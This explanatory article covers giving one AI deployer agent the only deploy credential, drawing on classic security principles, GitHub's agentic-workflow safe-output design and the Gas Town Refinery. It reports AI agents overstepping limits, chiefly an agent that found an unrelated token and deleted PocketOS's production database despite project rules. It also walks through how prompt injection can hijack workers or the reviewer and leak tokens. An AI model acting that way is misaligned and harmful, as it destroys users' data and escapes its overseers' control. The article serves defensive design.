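# Giving one AI agent the only deploy credential and having it check the other agents' requests

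## One agent with the deploy credential, and the security ideas behind it

Deploying software means putting a new version into production, the machines that serve customers. Only a holder of the deploy credential can change what runs there. The credential is a token or key, usually a long string of random characters. When AI agents (language models that can edit files, run commands and call other programs) write the software, each agent could have its own copy of the credential. Alternatively, one agent, the deployer, can hold the only copy. The other agents, the workers, prepare changes and send the deployer a request for each one, and the deployer checks the request before it ships anything.

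A deployer can be a single program or be split into a reviewer and an executor. The reviewer, usually a language model, decides whether to grant each request. The executor, ideally an ordinary program with no model in it, holds the credential and carries out the requests that the reviewer grants.

If ten agents each hold a copy of the deploy credential, an attacker can steal it from any of them, and an error by any of them can reach customers directly. Giving the credential to only one agent leaves one place to guard and one log to read. But it also concentrates the risk, because an attacker who fools or breaks into that agent gets all the deploy access at once, and nothing can ship while the agent is down.

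### The path of one request

The example throughout is an invented web shop with a payments database. Ten workers and one deployer maintain it, and the workers make 1,000 deploy requests a month, about 33 a day. Request 412 corrects the discount calculation for customers who enter two voucher codes. The shop was applying the second discount to the full price instead of the reduced price. The fix depends on which code was entered first, so the request also moves the codes from one database column into two new ones and deletes the old column. The deployer can undo the formula change by shipping the previous version again, but the deleted column can only be restored from a backup.

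The worker edits the source code and saves it to a shared repository. A build system turns the source into an artifact, which is the package, container image or bundle that production will run, and tests it. It also computes the artifact's digest, a short value derived from the file's contents. The digest changes if the file changes, so anyone can later compare digests to tell whether two files are the same. Some build systems add provenance, a signed statement of which source, build system and steps produced the artifact.

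The worker then sends a request that names the artifact by its digest, the service to update and the table to alter. The request should also carry the delegation chain, which is the record of who asked whom to act, from the first human or policy down to the agent making the request. The chain for request 412 shows that a pricing manager filed a ticket, and that worker 3 picked it up and passed it to worker 7, which handles database changes. The reviewer reads all this along with the changed code. If the reviewer grants the request, the executor presents the credential, production fetches the artifact with the stated digest, the table changes, and customers see the new prices.

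The deployer can err by granting a harmful request (a false approval) or refusing a harmless one (a false denial). At 1,000 requests a month, a deployer that refuses one harmless request in fifty produces about twenty false denials. One false approval on the payments database could easily do more damage than all twenty, but false denials also give people a reason to bypass the review.

### What a root token can do

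Deploy credentials vary widely in what they allow. A root token lets its holder do whatever the account can do, including shipping any artifact to any service, reading stored passwords, deleting databases along with their backups, and often issuing more tokens. A narrowly scoped token permits only listed actions on listed resources. Request 412 needs permission only to replace the running version of the checkout service and to alter one table, perhaps for ten minutes.

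It is easy to mistake a broad credential for a narrow one. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted production data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent used a token that PocketOS had created only to add and remove custom domains at its hosting provider, Railway. According to founder Jer Crane, as reported in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, nothing in Railway's token-creation process warned that the token also gave access to the provider's entire programming interface, including the command that deletes storage volumes. The deletion took nine seconds, and the last backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. Railway later restored the data from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

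A deployer would have helped PocketOS by keeping the token where the coding agent could not find it. But the token would have been just as powerful, and production would have been just as exposed if the deployer had granted one bad request. Whoever builds a gate therefore has to decide separately who holds the credential and how much it can do.

### Four situations the design must face

The simplest case is that a worker makes a mistake. Worker 7 writes the database change so that it deletes the old voucher column before copying the codes out of it. Worker 7 intends no harm and believes the description it attached to the request, but the description doesn't match what the code will do. PocketOS is an example of this case.

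A worker can also act on a prompt injection, which is hostile text that a model reads and treats as an instruction. Suppose worker 7 looks up the documentation of a voucher library, where an attacker has added an instruction for coding agents to install a "diagnostics" package that copies card numbers to an outside server. Request 412 then comes from the right worker, with a genuine ticket and a fluent justification, so it will pass a check of the sender's identity.

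The same attack can reach the deployer. Its reviewer has to read a request to judge it, so anyone who can write into the request, even in a code comment, can try to persuade the reviewer. An intruder could also take over the machine the executor runs on, without having to persuade the reviewer. A compromised deployer is the worst of the four cases because it can introduce the kinds of errors it was supposed to catch.

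Finally, the deployer may be down. A gate should normally fail closed, meaning that it refuses the action when a check errors, times out or otherwise can't be completed. This keeps unchecked changes out of production, but it also blocks urgent repairs, such as a fix for a discount bug that is losing the shop money. About 33 requests a day accumulate until the deployer is back. If somebody has kept a spare root token for such outages, whoever holds it can deploy without review, and the agent no longer has the only deploy credential.

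### What a guard has to satisfy

Most of these problems are older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them were hostile, had legitimate accounts and could run any program. A deployer is in much the same position when a worker is following an injected instruction. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamperproof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for someone to assure that its analysis and tests are complete.

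Anderson then compared a real machine with the list. The HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system, had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The register resembled a reference monitor, but its check was not always invoked, because programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson thought far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

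For a deployer, "always invoked" means that every change to production goes through it. Anderson added that any program allowed to skip the check is part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. A nightly maintenance script that can alter the payments database without the deployer's approval therefore counts as part of the deployer. "Tamperproof" means that workers cannot edit the deployer's code, its rules or the policy text its reviewer reads, even through a deploy request.

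### How much authority, and whose

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) collected eight design principles, two of which apply directly to the credential. The first, least privilege, is that every program should run with only the privileges its job needs. Under this principle, the executor should hold scoped tokens instead of a root token, and the reviewer should hold no tokens, because its job is to read and judge.

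Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. When different parties keep the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. A deployer that follows the principle treats the reviewer's approval as one key and requires a second from a different source before doing anything dangerous. For example, it might require a person to sign off on any change that deletes data.

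Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles matter as soon as someone writes the code. The first is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something harmless, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. The second is to check every access, and they distrust schemes that save time by remembering an earlier answer. If worker 7 loses permission to touch the payments database at noon, an approval cached at 11 a.m. should not let request 412 through at 1 p.m.

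Separation of duties applies the idea of the two-key lock to organisations, so that no single party can both prepare and authorise a sensitive action. David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, borrowing it from bookkeeping, where the clerk who orders goods should not also approve the payment. Under this rule, the agent that wrote a change never approves it, and the deployer writes no changes of its own. Clark and Wilson knew that collusion defeats the rule. With agents, it can fail even without collusion, because a worker and a reviewer built on the same model may miss the same errors.

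All of these rules limit what a party can do, but they don't settle on whose behalf a powerful program is acting at a given moment. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about this problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

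Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse output names in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The fault, he argued, was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the user and its licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and can give only capabilities the user already has.

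A deployer is a deputy because its purpose is to use authority that its clients lack. Hardy's lesson is that the deployer's permission to alter a table does not mean that request 412 may alter it. Each action has to run on authority tied to the specific request and its delegation chain, which "Checking who is asking and with what authority" covers.

### Taking the key away from the part that reads

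The closest precedent for the split between reviewer and executor is a change to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to a remote computer. The OpenSSH server has to read whatever strangers on the internet send it, and it needs superuser privilege, the Unix equivalent of a root token, for a few operations. Originally one process did both jobs, so a bug in the reading code could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

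Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server process in two. An unprivileged process handles all network traffic and sends requests for privileged operations to a small process called the monitor, which validates them and carries them out. The monitor never gives out the server's private key. Instead, it signs data that the unprivileged process submits and returns the signature. The monitor also tracks the login's progress and accepts only the few kinds of request valid at each stage, some of them only once. It shuts down if it receives an invalid request.

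After the division, about two thirds of the code (17,589 lines) ran without privilege. The privileged third was 8,391 lines, including 900 for the monitor itself. Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra privilege, on the rough assumption that bugs are spread evenly. Better evidence is that the design would have contained several serious holes from OpenSSH's past, including one in a third-party compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It also stopped two that were discovered only after it was built. Login time barely changed, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds without compression.

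Applied to a deployer, the design puts the reviewer in the unprivileged process because the reviewer is the part that reads untrusted text. The executor becomes the monitor. It accepts only a few types of request in a fixed order, uses the credential without revealing it, and stops if it receives anything malformed.

### A language model as part of the guard

The analogy is imperfect because the OpenSSH monitor could validate a request by itself. A few lines of code can check whether a password is right, but they can't determine whether request 412 calculates discounts correctly or whether a new package is really for diagnostics. That is why people put a language model in the deployer. If the executor carries out whatever the model approves, then the model is part of the reference monitor, and Anderson's third requirement applies to it.

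A language model capable of reviewing code is far too large to verify. Anderson gave up on a few hundred thousand instructions, and such a model has billions of numerical weights, none of which an auditor can read and declare correct. The main difficulty is that a language model has no firm boundary between its instructions and the data it handles, which ordinary checking code depends on. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but the NCSC expects no equivalent for language models. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the agency's warning that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'" and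 that the attack may never be totally mitigated. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be given a capability for each file, but a reviewer receives the operator's policy and the worker's text in one stream, and nobody knows how to reliably mark the authority of each sentence.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and to consider whether a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should use a language model at all. That is a serious question for a payments database. The case for keeping the model is that fixed rules cannot interpret a discount formula, and a person who has to read 33 requests a day will skim some of them.

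A workable compromise is to keep the model out of the part that has to be verifiable. The executor uses ordinary code to enforce every rule that such code can check, including whether the digest matches, whether this worker may touch this table, and whether the change deletes a column and so needs a person's signature. Each request needs the reviewer's approval but must also pass these checks. An attacker who persuades the reviewer to approve a request therefore gains only what the fixed rules already allow, and a comment in the code of request 412 cannot remove the signature requirement.

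The fixed rules still allow a lot. A wrong discount formula passes every one of them, and the package that steals card numbers might too. Only the reviewer's judgement can catch these, and its operator has error rates measured on test cases rather than proof that it will. Anderson was unimpressed by that sort of evidence. He wrote that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, we can conclude only that its security is unknown.

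## Choosing where the deploy credential sits

A hijacked model, one that is following an attacker's instructions, can immediately do anything its own credentials allow. To do more, it has to get past another program or a person. The builder of a gate has four options for the deploy credential: give every worker its own, have one model both judge requests and hold the credential, have a model judge requests while an ordinary program holds the credential, or use fixed rules with no model involved.

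### What a hijacked model can do in each form

When every worker has its own scoped credential, there is no deployer. Worker 7 might hold a token for the checkout service and worker 2 a token for the product pages. An attacker who hijacks worker 7 can then ship any code to checkout without approval, including the package that copies card numbers, but can't deploy to the product pages. Separate credentials suit work that is easy to divide and easy to undo, such as preview sites and internal dashboards. They protect production only if no token is broader than its owner thinks, as the PocketOS token was.

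A single model that judges requests and holds the token is the quickest deployer to build, because the operator only has to give an agent a token, a command line and a written policy. The workers can no longer deploy directly, but the deployer reads text they write, and the same process can run commands with the token. An injected comment in a request could hijack the model and make it ship something no worker asked for, or delete whatever the token lets it delete. The hijacked model could also print the token into a log the attacker can read. The attacker could then keep deploying after the operator has switched the agent off, until someone revokes the token. A written policy can't block any of this, because it is only text that the model reads. This design is fine for prototypes, and for services where a stolen token could do little harm.

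In the split modelled on OpenSSH, a model reviews requests while an ordinary program, the executor, holds the token. How much a hijacked reviewer can do at once depends on what the executor accepts from it. If the reviewer writes the command that the executor runs, the attacker can choose any action the rules permit. A safer design has the executor take the action from the worker's original request and accept only a yes or no from the reviewer. An attacker who hijacks the reviewer through a comment in request 412 can then get that request approved but can't substitute a different action. This design suits changes that someone has to understand before they ship, such as a new discount formula.

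If the deployer uses only fixed rules to approve changes, it contains no model to hijack. But an attacker who hijacks a worker can immediately deploy anything the rules allow, without anyone reading the change. This is acceptable when a program can check whether a change is safe, as with restarting a service, going back to the previous version, or adding servers up to a set number.

One system can mix these forms. The web shop could give workers their own tokens for a preview site, use fixed rules for restarts and rollbacks, and send everything that touches code or a table to a reviewer. The reviewer would have fewer requests to read, and the shop could still roll back to yesterday's version while the model was down.

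### What centralising buys, in numbers

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance per year of compromising any given holder of a deploy credential, and ten workers each hold one. These figures are assumptions. The chance that all ten workers avoid compromise that year is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the attacker has about an 18% chance of getting deploy access from at least one of them.

Now give the only credential to a deployer, which the attacker also has a 2% chance of compromising directly. The workers are as easy to compromise as before, but a compromised worker has to turn the deployer, meaning that it has to get something harmful shipped. Call the probability that it succeeds r. Each worker then leads to harm with probability 0.02r, so the yearly chance of a harmful deployment is

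1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.02r)¹⁰

| Chance that a compromised worker turns the deployer (r) | Yearly chance of a harmful deployment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% |
| 0.9 | 18.3% |
| 1 | 19.9% |

A deployer that stops nine compromised workers in ten cuts the risk from 18% to about 4%. When r is about 0.9, the deployer makes no difference. Above that, it makes the risk slightly worse because the attacker has an eleventh process to target. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the checks, and an operator gains very little by moving the credential without building good ones.

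It is easy to underestimate r, because it covers everything a compromised worker tries in a year. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves only 1% of harmful requests. A hijacked worker that sends 100 of them, which is one worker's normal share of the shop's monthly requests, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through if the attempts are independent. The yearly risk is then about 14%. If the deployer suspends a worker after three refusals, r falls to about 3% and the yearly risk to 2.6%. A limit on retries may therefore be worth as much as a more accurate reviewer. ("Judging whether a change is safe to ship" covers how accurate reviewers are.)

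The table also leaves out how much damage each breach does. If each of the ten workers holds a token for one of ten services, the chance of at least one breach is still 18%, but the expected loss is only 0.2 services a year. If the deployer holds a root token, a successful attack can compromise all ten services, so the expected loss is about 0.39 services a year even at r = 0.1. On this measure, ten well-scoped tokens are safer than a deployer with a root token.

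The deployer is safer if its executor checks which worker may touch which service, because a hijacked worker can then misuse the deployer only against that worker's own service. With r = 0.1, the yearly risk to the payments database is 2.2%, slightly more than the 2% if the payments worker holds its own token, because someone could also compromise the deployer directly. If the executor is ten times harder to compromise than a worker, the risk falls to 0.4%. That level of security is plausible for a small program that reads only fixed fields, but not for a model with a command line.

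All these figures assume that compromises happen independently, and they may not. Ten workers built on the same model might read the same poisoned documentation around the same time. If the reviewer is built on that model too, it may accept the argument that fooled them, which would make r high just when several workers are hostile.

### How GitHub splits the reviewer from the executor

GitHub, which hosts source code for other organisations, has published a detailed design in which a model judges and a program holds the token. Its GitHub Actions service runs automated jobs on stored code, and a newer product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, puts AI agents into those jobs. These agents mostly file issues (entries in a project's task list), write comments and propose code changes. They don't ship artifacts to a production server, but a designer has to solve the same credential problem.

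In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, every program can see the same files and environment variables, including any tokens stored there. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, an agent compromised by prompt injection could therefore search configuration files and logs for credentials, then publish them in a comment. GitHub's designers assume the agent will try to do this and will also misuse any channel it has a legitimate reason to use.

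The agent works in a job with a read-only GitHub token. It runs in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, behind a firewall that limits which internet addresses it can reach. Separate containers hold the keys to the language model and the agent's other tools, and pass messages between the agent and those services.

When the agent wants to change something, it calls a tool such as "create issue" and fills in the fields. A small server checks the format of the fields and adds the request to a file. Nothing on GitHub has changed yet. The agent receives an identifier, which GitHub's *Safe Outputs* says confirms only that the server recorded the request. The agent then exits, and later jobs process the file. This timing helps with security because an agent that has exited can't argue with the reviewer or reword a refused request.

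GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives the next job, reviewing, to a second AI agent that reads the requests, the proposed code changes and the original task, but not the live repository. The agent has no write permissions. It answers yes or no on each of three problems: a prompt injection, a leaked secret and a malicious code change. The workflow stops if any answer is yes or if the detection job itself fails.

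According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the detector uses the same AI engine as the main agent unless the owner chooses another, which risks the shared blind spots described above. The owner can also replace the model with fixed scanners, which leaves only rules, or switch detection off with one line of configuration. GitHub lists temporarily disabling detection as a way to troubleshoot a detector that always fails, and owners who get a lot of false denials will be tempted to leave it off.

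If the detector passes the requests, a separate write job, the executor, downloads the file. The executor makes most of the fixed checks itself instead of relying on the detector. Before calling GitHub, it checks the format again, counts the requests, removes suspicious content and links to unapproved sites from the text, checks which repository each request would change, and resolves references between requests.

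### What the specification requires

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (working draft, 1 October 2026) turns this design into testable rules. Its first four architectural requirements would suit almost any deployer.

- AR1 bans write permissions from the agent's job. Even looking up which users a comment may mention, a minor task that needs extra access, has to wait for the trusted job.
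- AR2 makes GitHub's own storage the only route for requests. The agent may not pass them through environment variables, network connections or shared folders, because storage provides logs, access control and evidence of tampering.
- AR3 limits each write job to the permissions its operations need. A job that creates issues can write issues but cannot change pull requests, which are proposed changes to the source code.
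- AR4 forbids any path by which the agent could obtain the write job's credentials. The rule covers prompts, logs, error messages and generated files as well as the obvious places. It also forbids using one external service's credential in place of another's.

GitHub checks the first and third requirements partly with a script that reads the workflow's configuration. The second and fourth depend on people inspecting the code. This is a particular weakness for AR4, because one careless error message is enough to violate it, and a script that reads declared permissions would not detect the violation.

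The specification also caps how many operations of each type an agent can request. By default, an agent can create one issue, propose one code change and close up to ten pull requests per run. If an agent exceeds the cap for one type, the write job rejects all its requests of that type rather than carrying out the first few. The equivalent for a deployer would be a cap of one deployment per approved task. But the caps apply to a single run, and GitHub lists repeatedly using up the full allowance as a possible attack, which it addresses with monitoring and quotas. The retry arithmetic above is a reason to add a limit per worker that carries over between runs.

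The rules on targets deal with Hardy's confused deputy. If a comment on pull request 88 starts a workflow, the agent's reply goes to that pull request by default, because the write job takes the number from the comment event and ignores any number the agent supplies. The workflow's author can also fix the target in advance. The agent can choose the target only if the author explicitly enters a wildcard. Otherwise, the job must stop if the final target differs from the authorised one. A deployer could do the same for request 412 by taking the table name from the approved ticket instead of worker 7's message.

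Requests to change a different repository need that repository's exact name on a list of permitted targets. If there is no list, the write job refuses them. A list for one type of operation replaces the general list instead of narrowing it, so a broad entry in that list can permit targets that the ownerExcluded from the general one.

If an error occurs, the specification requires the write job to reject the operation instead of continuing with weaker checks. However, one invalid request doesn't normally stop the others in the batch, which could cause problems for request 412. If the database change succeeds but the new version of the checkout service fails to ship, the old code will look for a column that no longer exists. An agent can mark one operation as depending on another, so that the second runs only if the first succeeds. But this is optional, and GitHub doesn't undo operations that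 have already succeeded. For a deployment, the executor should set the order itself and have a plan for recovering from a half-finished change.

GitHub acknowledges that an agent can still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within its limits, as with the wrong discount formula. The remedies it offers are monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review. GitHub also acknowledges in the specification that anyone who compromises the source repository can rewrite the workflow, including its limits.

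One of the listed threats shows how the agent could still influence a push despite the split. The agent can write to a working folder, and a program that holds a GitHub token later looks there for the code to push. The agent could plant a subfolder that pretends to be the right repository. GitHub's defences include consulting a list of known folders first and checking the permitted targets before any push, but GitHub accepts that a fake folder can still redirect a permitted push. In this entry, the server that records the agent's requests holds the token, which is hard to reconcile with the specification's diagram, where that server has no access to GitHub's API. Anyone adapting the design should find out which process holds the token, because the argument for the split depends on it.

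All of this is GitHub's description of its own product. It explains why an attack should be difficult but includes no measurements of how often attacks succeed.

### Which outputs can merge code

Merging a pull request adds the proposed change to the project's shared code, usually on a branch (a line of development) called main. Merging and deploying are separate steps, but many teams automatically deploy whatever reaches main. On those teams, permission to merge is a deploy credential, even if nobody thinks of it as one.

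GitHub's "merge-pull-request" output merges a change after "policy gates" pass. GitHub marks it as experimental and limits it to one merge per run by default. The owner's configuration and the gates that apply determine whether a person has to review the change first, so a workflow can merge code with no human involved. The more common "create-pull-request" output only proposes a change and leaves the merge to someone else.

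Two other outputs need the same care, even though neither merges anything. "Dispatch-workflow" lets the agent start as many as three other workflows, and if one of them deploys the shop, the agent can deploy by starting it. "Approve-workflow-run" lets the agent approve a workflow that is waiting for permission to run. An owner who enables either output has to check what the other workflows can do.

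None of the built-in outputs sends an artifact to a production server. An owner can add a custom job that does, and that job can hold the production credential. The agent can call the job like any other tool. The owner then has to write the deployment checks, such as whether the digest matches and whether the requesting worker is allowed to alter a given table.

### Gas Town's Refinery

In Gas Town, an open-source system that runs ten or more coding agents at once, a single agent called the Refinery merges the work of all the worker agents, called "polecats". According to Eichhorst in *Full Control*, Steve Yegge released the system on 1 January 2026 after seventeen days of development and took its vocabulary from the Mad Max films.

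When a worker finishes a task, it puts its code on its own branch and files a merge request. The Refinery combines several requests and runs the tests on the result. If the tests pass, it merges the whole batch into main. If they fail, it splits the batch to find the change responsible and merges the good ones. Eight sound changes therefore need one round of tests instead of eight. The Refinery also applies quality criteria. Eichhorst reports that users set these through review presets and a project file called CLAUDE.md.

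So the Refinery both judges changes and merges them. For a team that ships whatever reaches main, it is close to a single model holding the token. Gas Town (2026) describes failed merge requests as "either fixed inline or re-dispatched". If the Refinery does the inline fixing, it approves code it wrote, which separation of duties forbids. Gas Town's *Integration Branches* explains that the Refinery can also merge related tasks into an intermediate branch and later merge the whole group into main, on command or automatically. An automatic merge could send weeks of work to production in one step.

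The introduction to Gas Town 1.0.0, published in April 2026, states that "polecats never push directly to main". By default, only instructions stop these workers from doing so: they are told to leave merging to the Refinery, the only agent that merges. Gas Town's *Sandboxed Polecat Execution (exitbox + daytona)* (2026), a design proposal from a month earlier, describes every worker as running under the user's own account with "full access to the host filesystem, network, and credentials". If that account can push to main, so can every worker. The proposal also calls credential theft a real threat and warns that a worker could issue Gas Town commands under a false identity.

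The rest of the documentation supports the same conclusion. The Refinery and the workers use linked working folders that share one underlying copy of the repository, according to Gas Town's description of its architecture. Sharing a copy doesn't give the Refinery its own credential. A page on the hooks that intercept agents' actions lists a not-yet-built guard against dangerous commands and, further down, an audit of code pushes. An unconfined worker can write to the user's files, so it could presumably edit the settings that determine whether the Refinery runs tests.

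Gas Town offers enforcement as an option. An operator can run workers in containers and connect them through a proxy, a program that relays their commands and code. Gas Town's *gt-proxy-server and gt-proxy-client* explains that each worker gets a certificate containing its name. A worker called "rust" can push only to branches whose names begin with "polecat/rust-". The proxy refuses any push to main, even from a hijacked worker, before it reaches the version-control software. The proxy also keeps its own tokens out of the commands it runs for workers.

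The proxy has gaps, some of which Gas Town documents itself. It doesn't stop a container from contacting GitHub directly or protect files that the operator has shared with the container. A worker that finds a GitHub token in one of those files can bypass the proxy ("Removing every other route to production" deals with stray credentials). If any of three settings is missing, the program that forwards a worker's commands silently tries to run the real command locally instead of stopping. Gas Town presents this as a convenience, because the same program then works inside and outside a container, but a configuration mistake could leave an operator believing that the proxy is in use when it isn't.

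Version 1.0.0 also added a direct connection to GitHub's merge queues and more controls on agents, according to heise online's *Gas Town controls what automated agents are allowed*. Enforcing the rule at GitHub makes sense because a worker can't edit GitHub's settings by changing files on the developer's computer. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that an owner can set requirements for every push to a branch, such as passing automated checks. But GitHub can't tell the Refinery from a worker if both use the same token. To make the Refinery's role exclusive, the owner has to give it a separate identity, allow only that identity to merge into main, and keep its key where the workers' account can't read it.

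## Removing every other route to production

Giving the deployer its own identity achieves little if production still accepts other identities. The arithmetic in "Choosing where the deploy credential sits" applies only if a compromised worker has to get its change past the deployer. If worker 7 can also open the payments database with a password from an old configuration file, it never has to send a request, so the quality of the reviewer makes no difference. Routes like this accumulate as people set up tools and fix urgent problems, so the operator has to look for them.

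### Making the inventory

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, suggests asking which identities programs can use to log in to a company's systems, who owns those identities, and what they can access. A deployer can answer these questions most easily by working backwards from production.

1. List every identity that production accepts. Go through the hosting provider, the database, the package registry and the domain settings, and write down each person, service account, token, key and database user that can change something. Record who owns it and what it can do.
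2. Search for stored copies of those credentials in repositories (including old versions of files), environment variables, build logs, build machines, laptops, chat messages and tickets.
3. Trace the indirect routes, by which a worker can change production without holding any credential for it.
4. Write down the most destructive thing each identity can do and how someone would undo it. Check whether the same identity can delete the backups.
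5. Compare production's own logs with the deployer's. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a service called CloudTrail records each use of a role, and AWS recommends auditing those records. A change that matches no deploy request came by a route missing from the list.

The operator can then revoke each identity, narrow its permissions, or make its owner go through the deployer. Anything that must keep direct access counts as part of the deployer under Anderson's rule and needs the same protection.

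The search in step 2 can find many credentials. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), developers added 28,649,024 new secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) to public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Secrets leaked in 3.2% of commits (saved changes) made with the agent Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The agent may not have caused the difference, since the people who use it may work on different kinds of project. The search also needs to cover more than source code, because about 28% of the incidents began entirely outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira.

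Build machines need a careful search. GitGuardian analysed credentials stolen in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack and found that 59% of the 6,943 compromised machines were build machines rather than personal workstations. The data contained 33,185 different secrets but 294,842 copies of them, or about nine of each, so deleting one copy will often leave others. Revoking the secret at the service that issued it is safer, but many owners never do. Of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

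### Indirect routes

A worker with no production credential can still change production if an automated system passes its change along. The web shop has at least four such routes. The last row of the table also lists a direct route, a database login that workers use to run migrations by hand.

| Route | What a worker could do | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline configuration | Edit the file that lists the build system's steps, and add a step that uses the deploy credential | Keep the deployment steps in a repository that workers cannot change |
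| Automatic deployment | Push to main, which the hosting provider then ships | Turn automatic deployment off, or let only the deployer merge into main |
| Base image or dependency | Change the ready-made system image or voucher library that the next build pulls in | Fix each one to a digest, and treat a new digest as a deploy request |
| Feature flag | Flip a setting that activates a discount formula already sitting unused in production | Let only the executor write to the flag service |
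| Manual database migration | Connect to the payments database and delete the voucher column directly | Remove the workers' production database accounts, and run migrations through the executor |

Feature flags are easy to overlook because flipping one doesn't change any artifact. It can change the prices customers see while the digest and provenance stay the same.

An environment that an operator thinks is closed may still accept automatic deployments. Railway, the hosting provider in the PocketOS case, lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, so that other team members can't see its settings or logs. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that those members can still deploy to it by pushing code. Railway has since given each service connected to GitHub a switch for automatic deployment, which a shop with a deployer should turn off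 for production.

A worker with direct database access also has to know which database it is connected to. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data. The model was newer than the one at PocketOS, which had made much the same mistake three months earlier.

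### The PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the PocketOS deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day.

According to Crane, the agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It came across a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database on Railway. It searched for a token it could use to do this and found the custom-domain token in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway deleted the production database in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

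Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too, and the only backup left was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

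The project had explicit safety rules, which the agent quoted when Crane asked it to explain itself. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rules didn't stop the command, and Crane seems right that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

In his post giving Railway's account, Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request like one from any script with a valid token. He and Crane disagree about how much choice PocketOS had. Crane called every Railway token "effectively root", while Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one that covers a single project and can be restricted to one environment. The token in the file was the broadest type, which covers the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the creation process didn't make it obvious which type to pick. His list also partly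 supports Crane, because the types differ in which projects they cover but not in which operations they allow. A project token for managing production domains could presumably have deleted production volumes too.

Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer has configured any. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message that Railway had recovered the data.

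Before the incident, anyone who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same delay for the API. Railway now delays deleting the backups too. These delays would have saved PocketOS, because Crane noticed the deletion at once. But a volume deleted on Friday afternoon would be gone if nobody looked until Monday. The delay also covers only volumes, so an agent with the database password could still delete the tables inside one.

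The inventory would have found the faults at PocketOS. The search for stored copies (step 2) would have found the token in an unrelated file. Listing what each identity can do (step 1) would have shown how broad the token's access was, provided somebody tested it instead of assuming it could do only what it was created for. Trying to list the company's storage volumes with the token would have been a harmless test, and success would have shown that its access extended well beyond domains.

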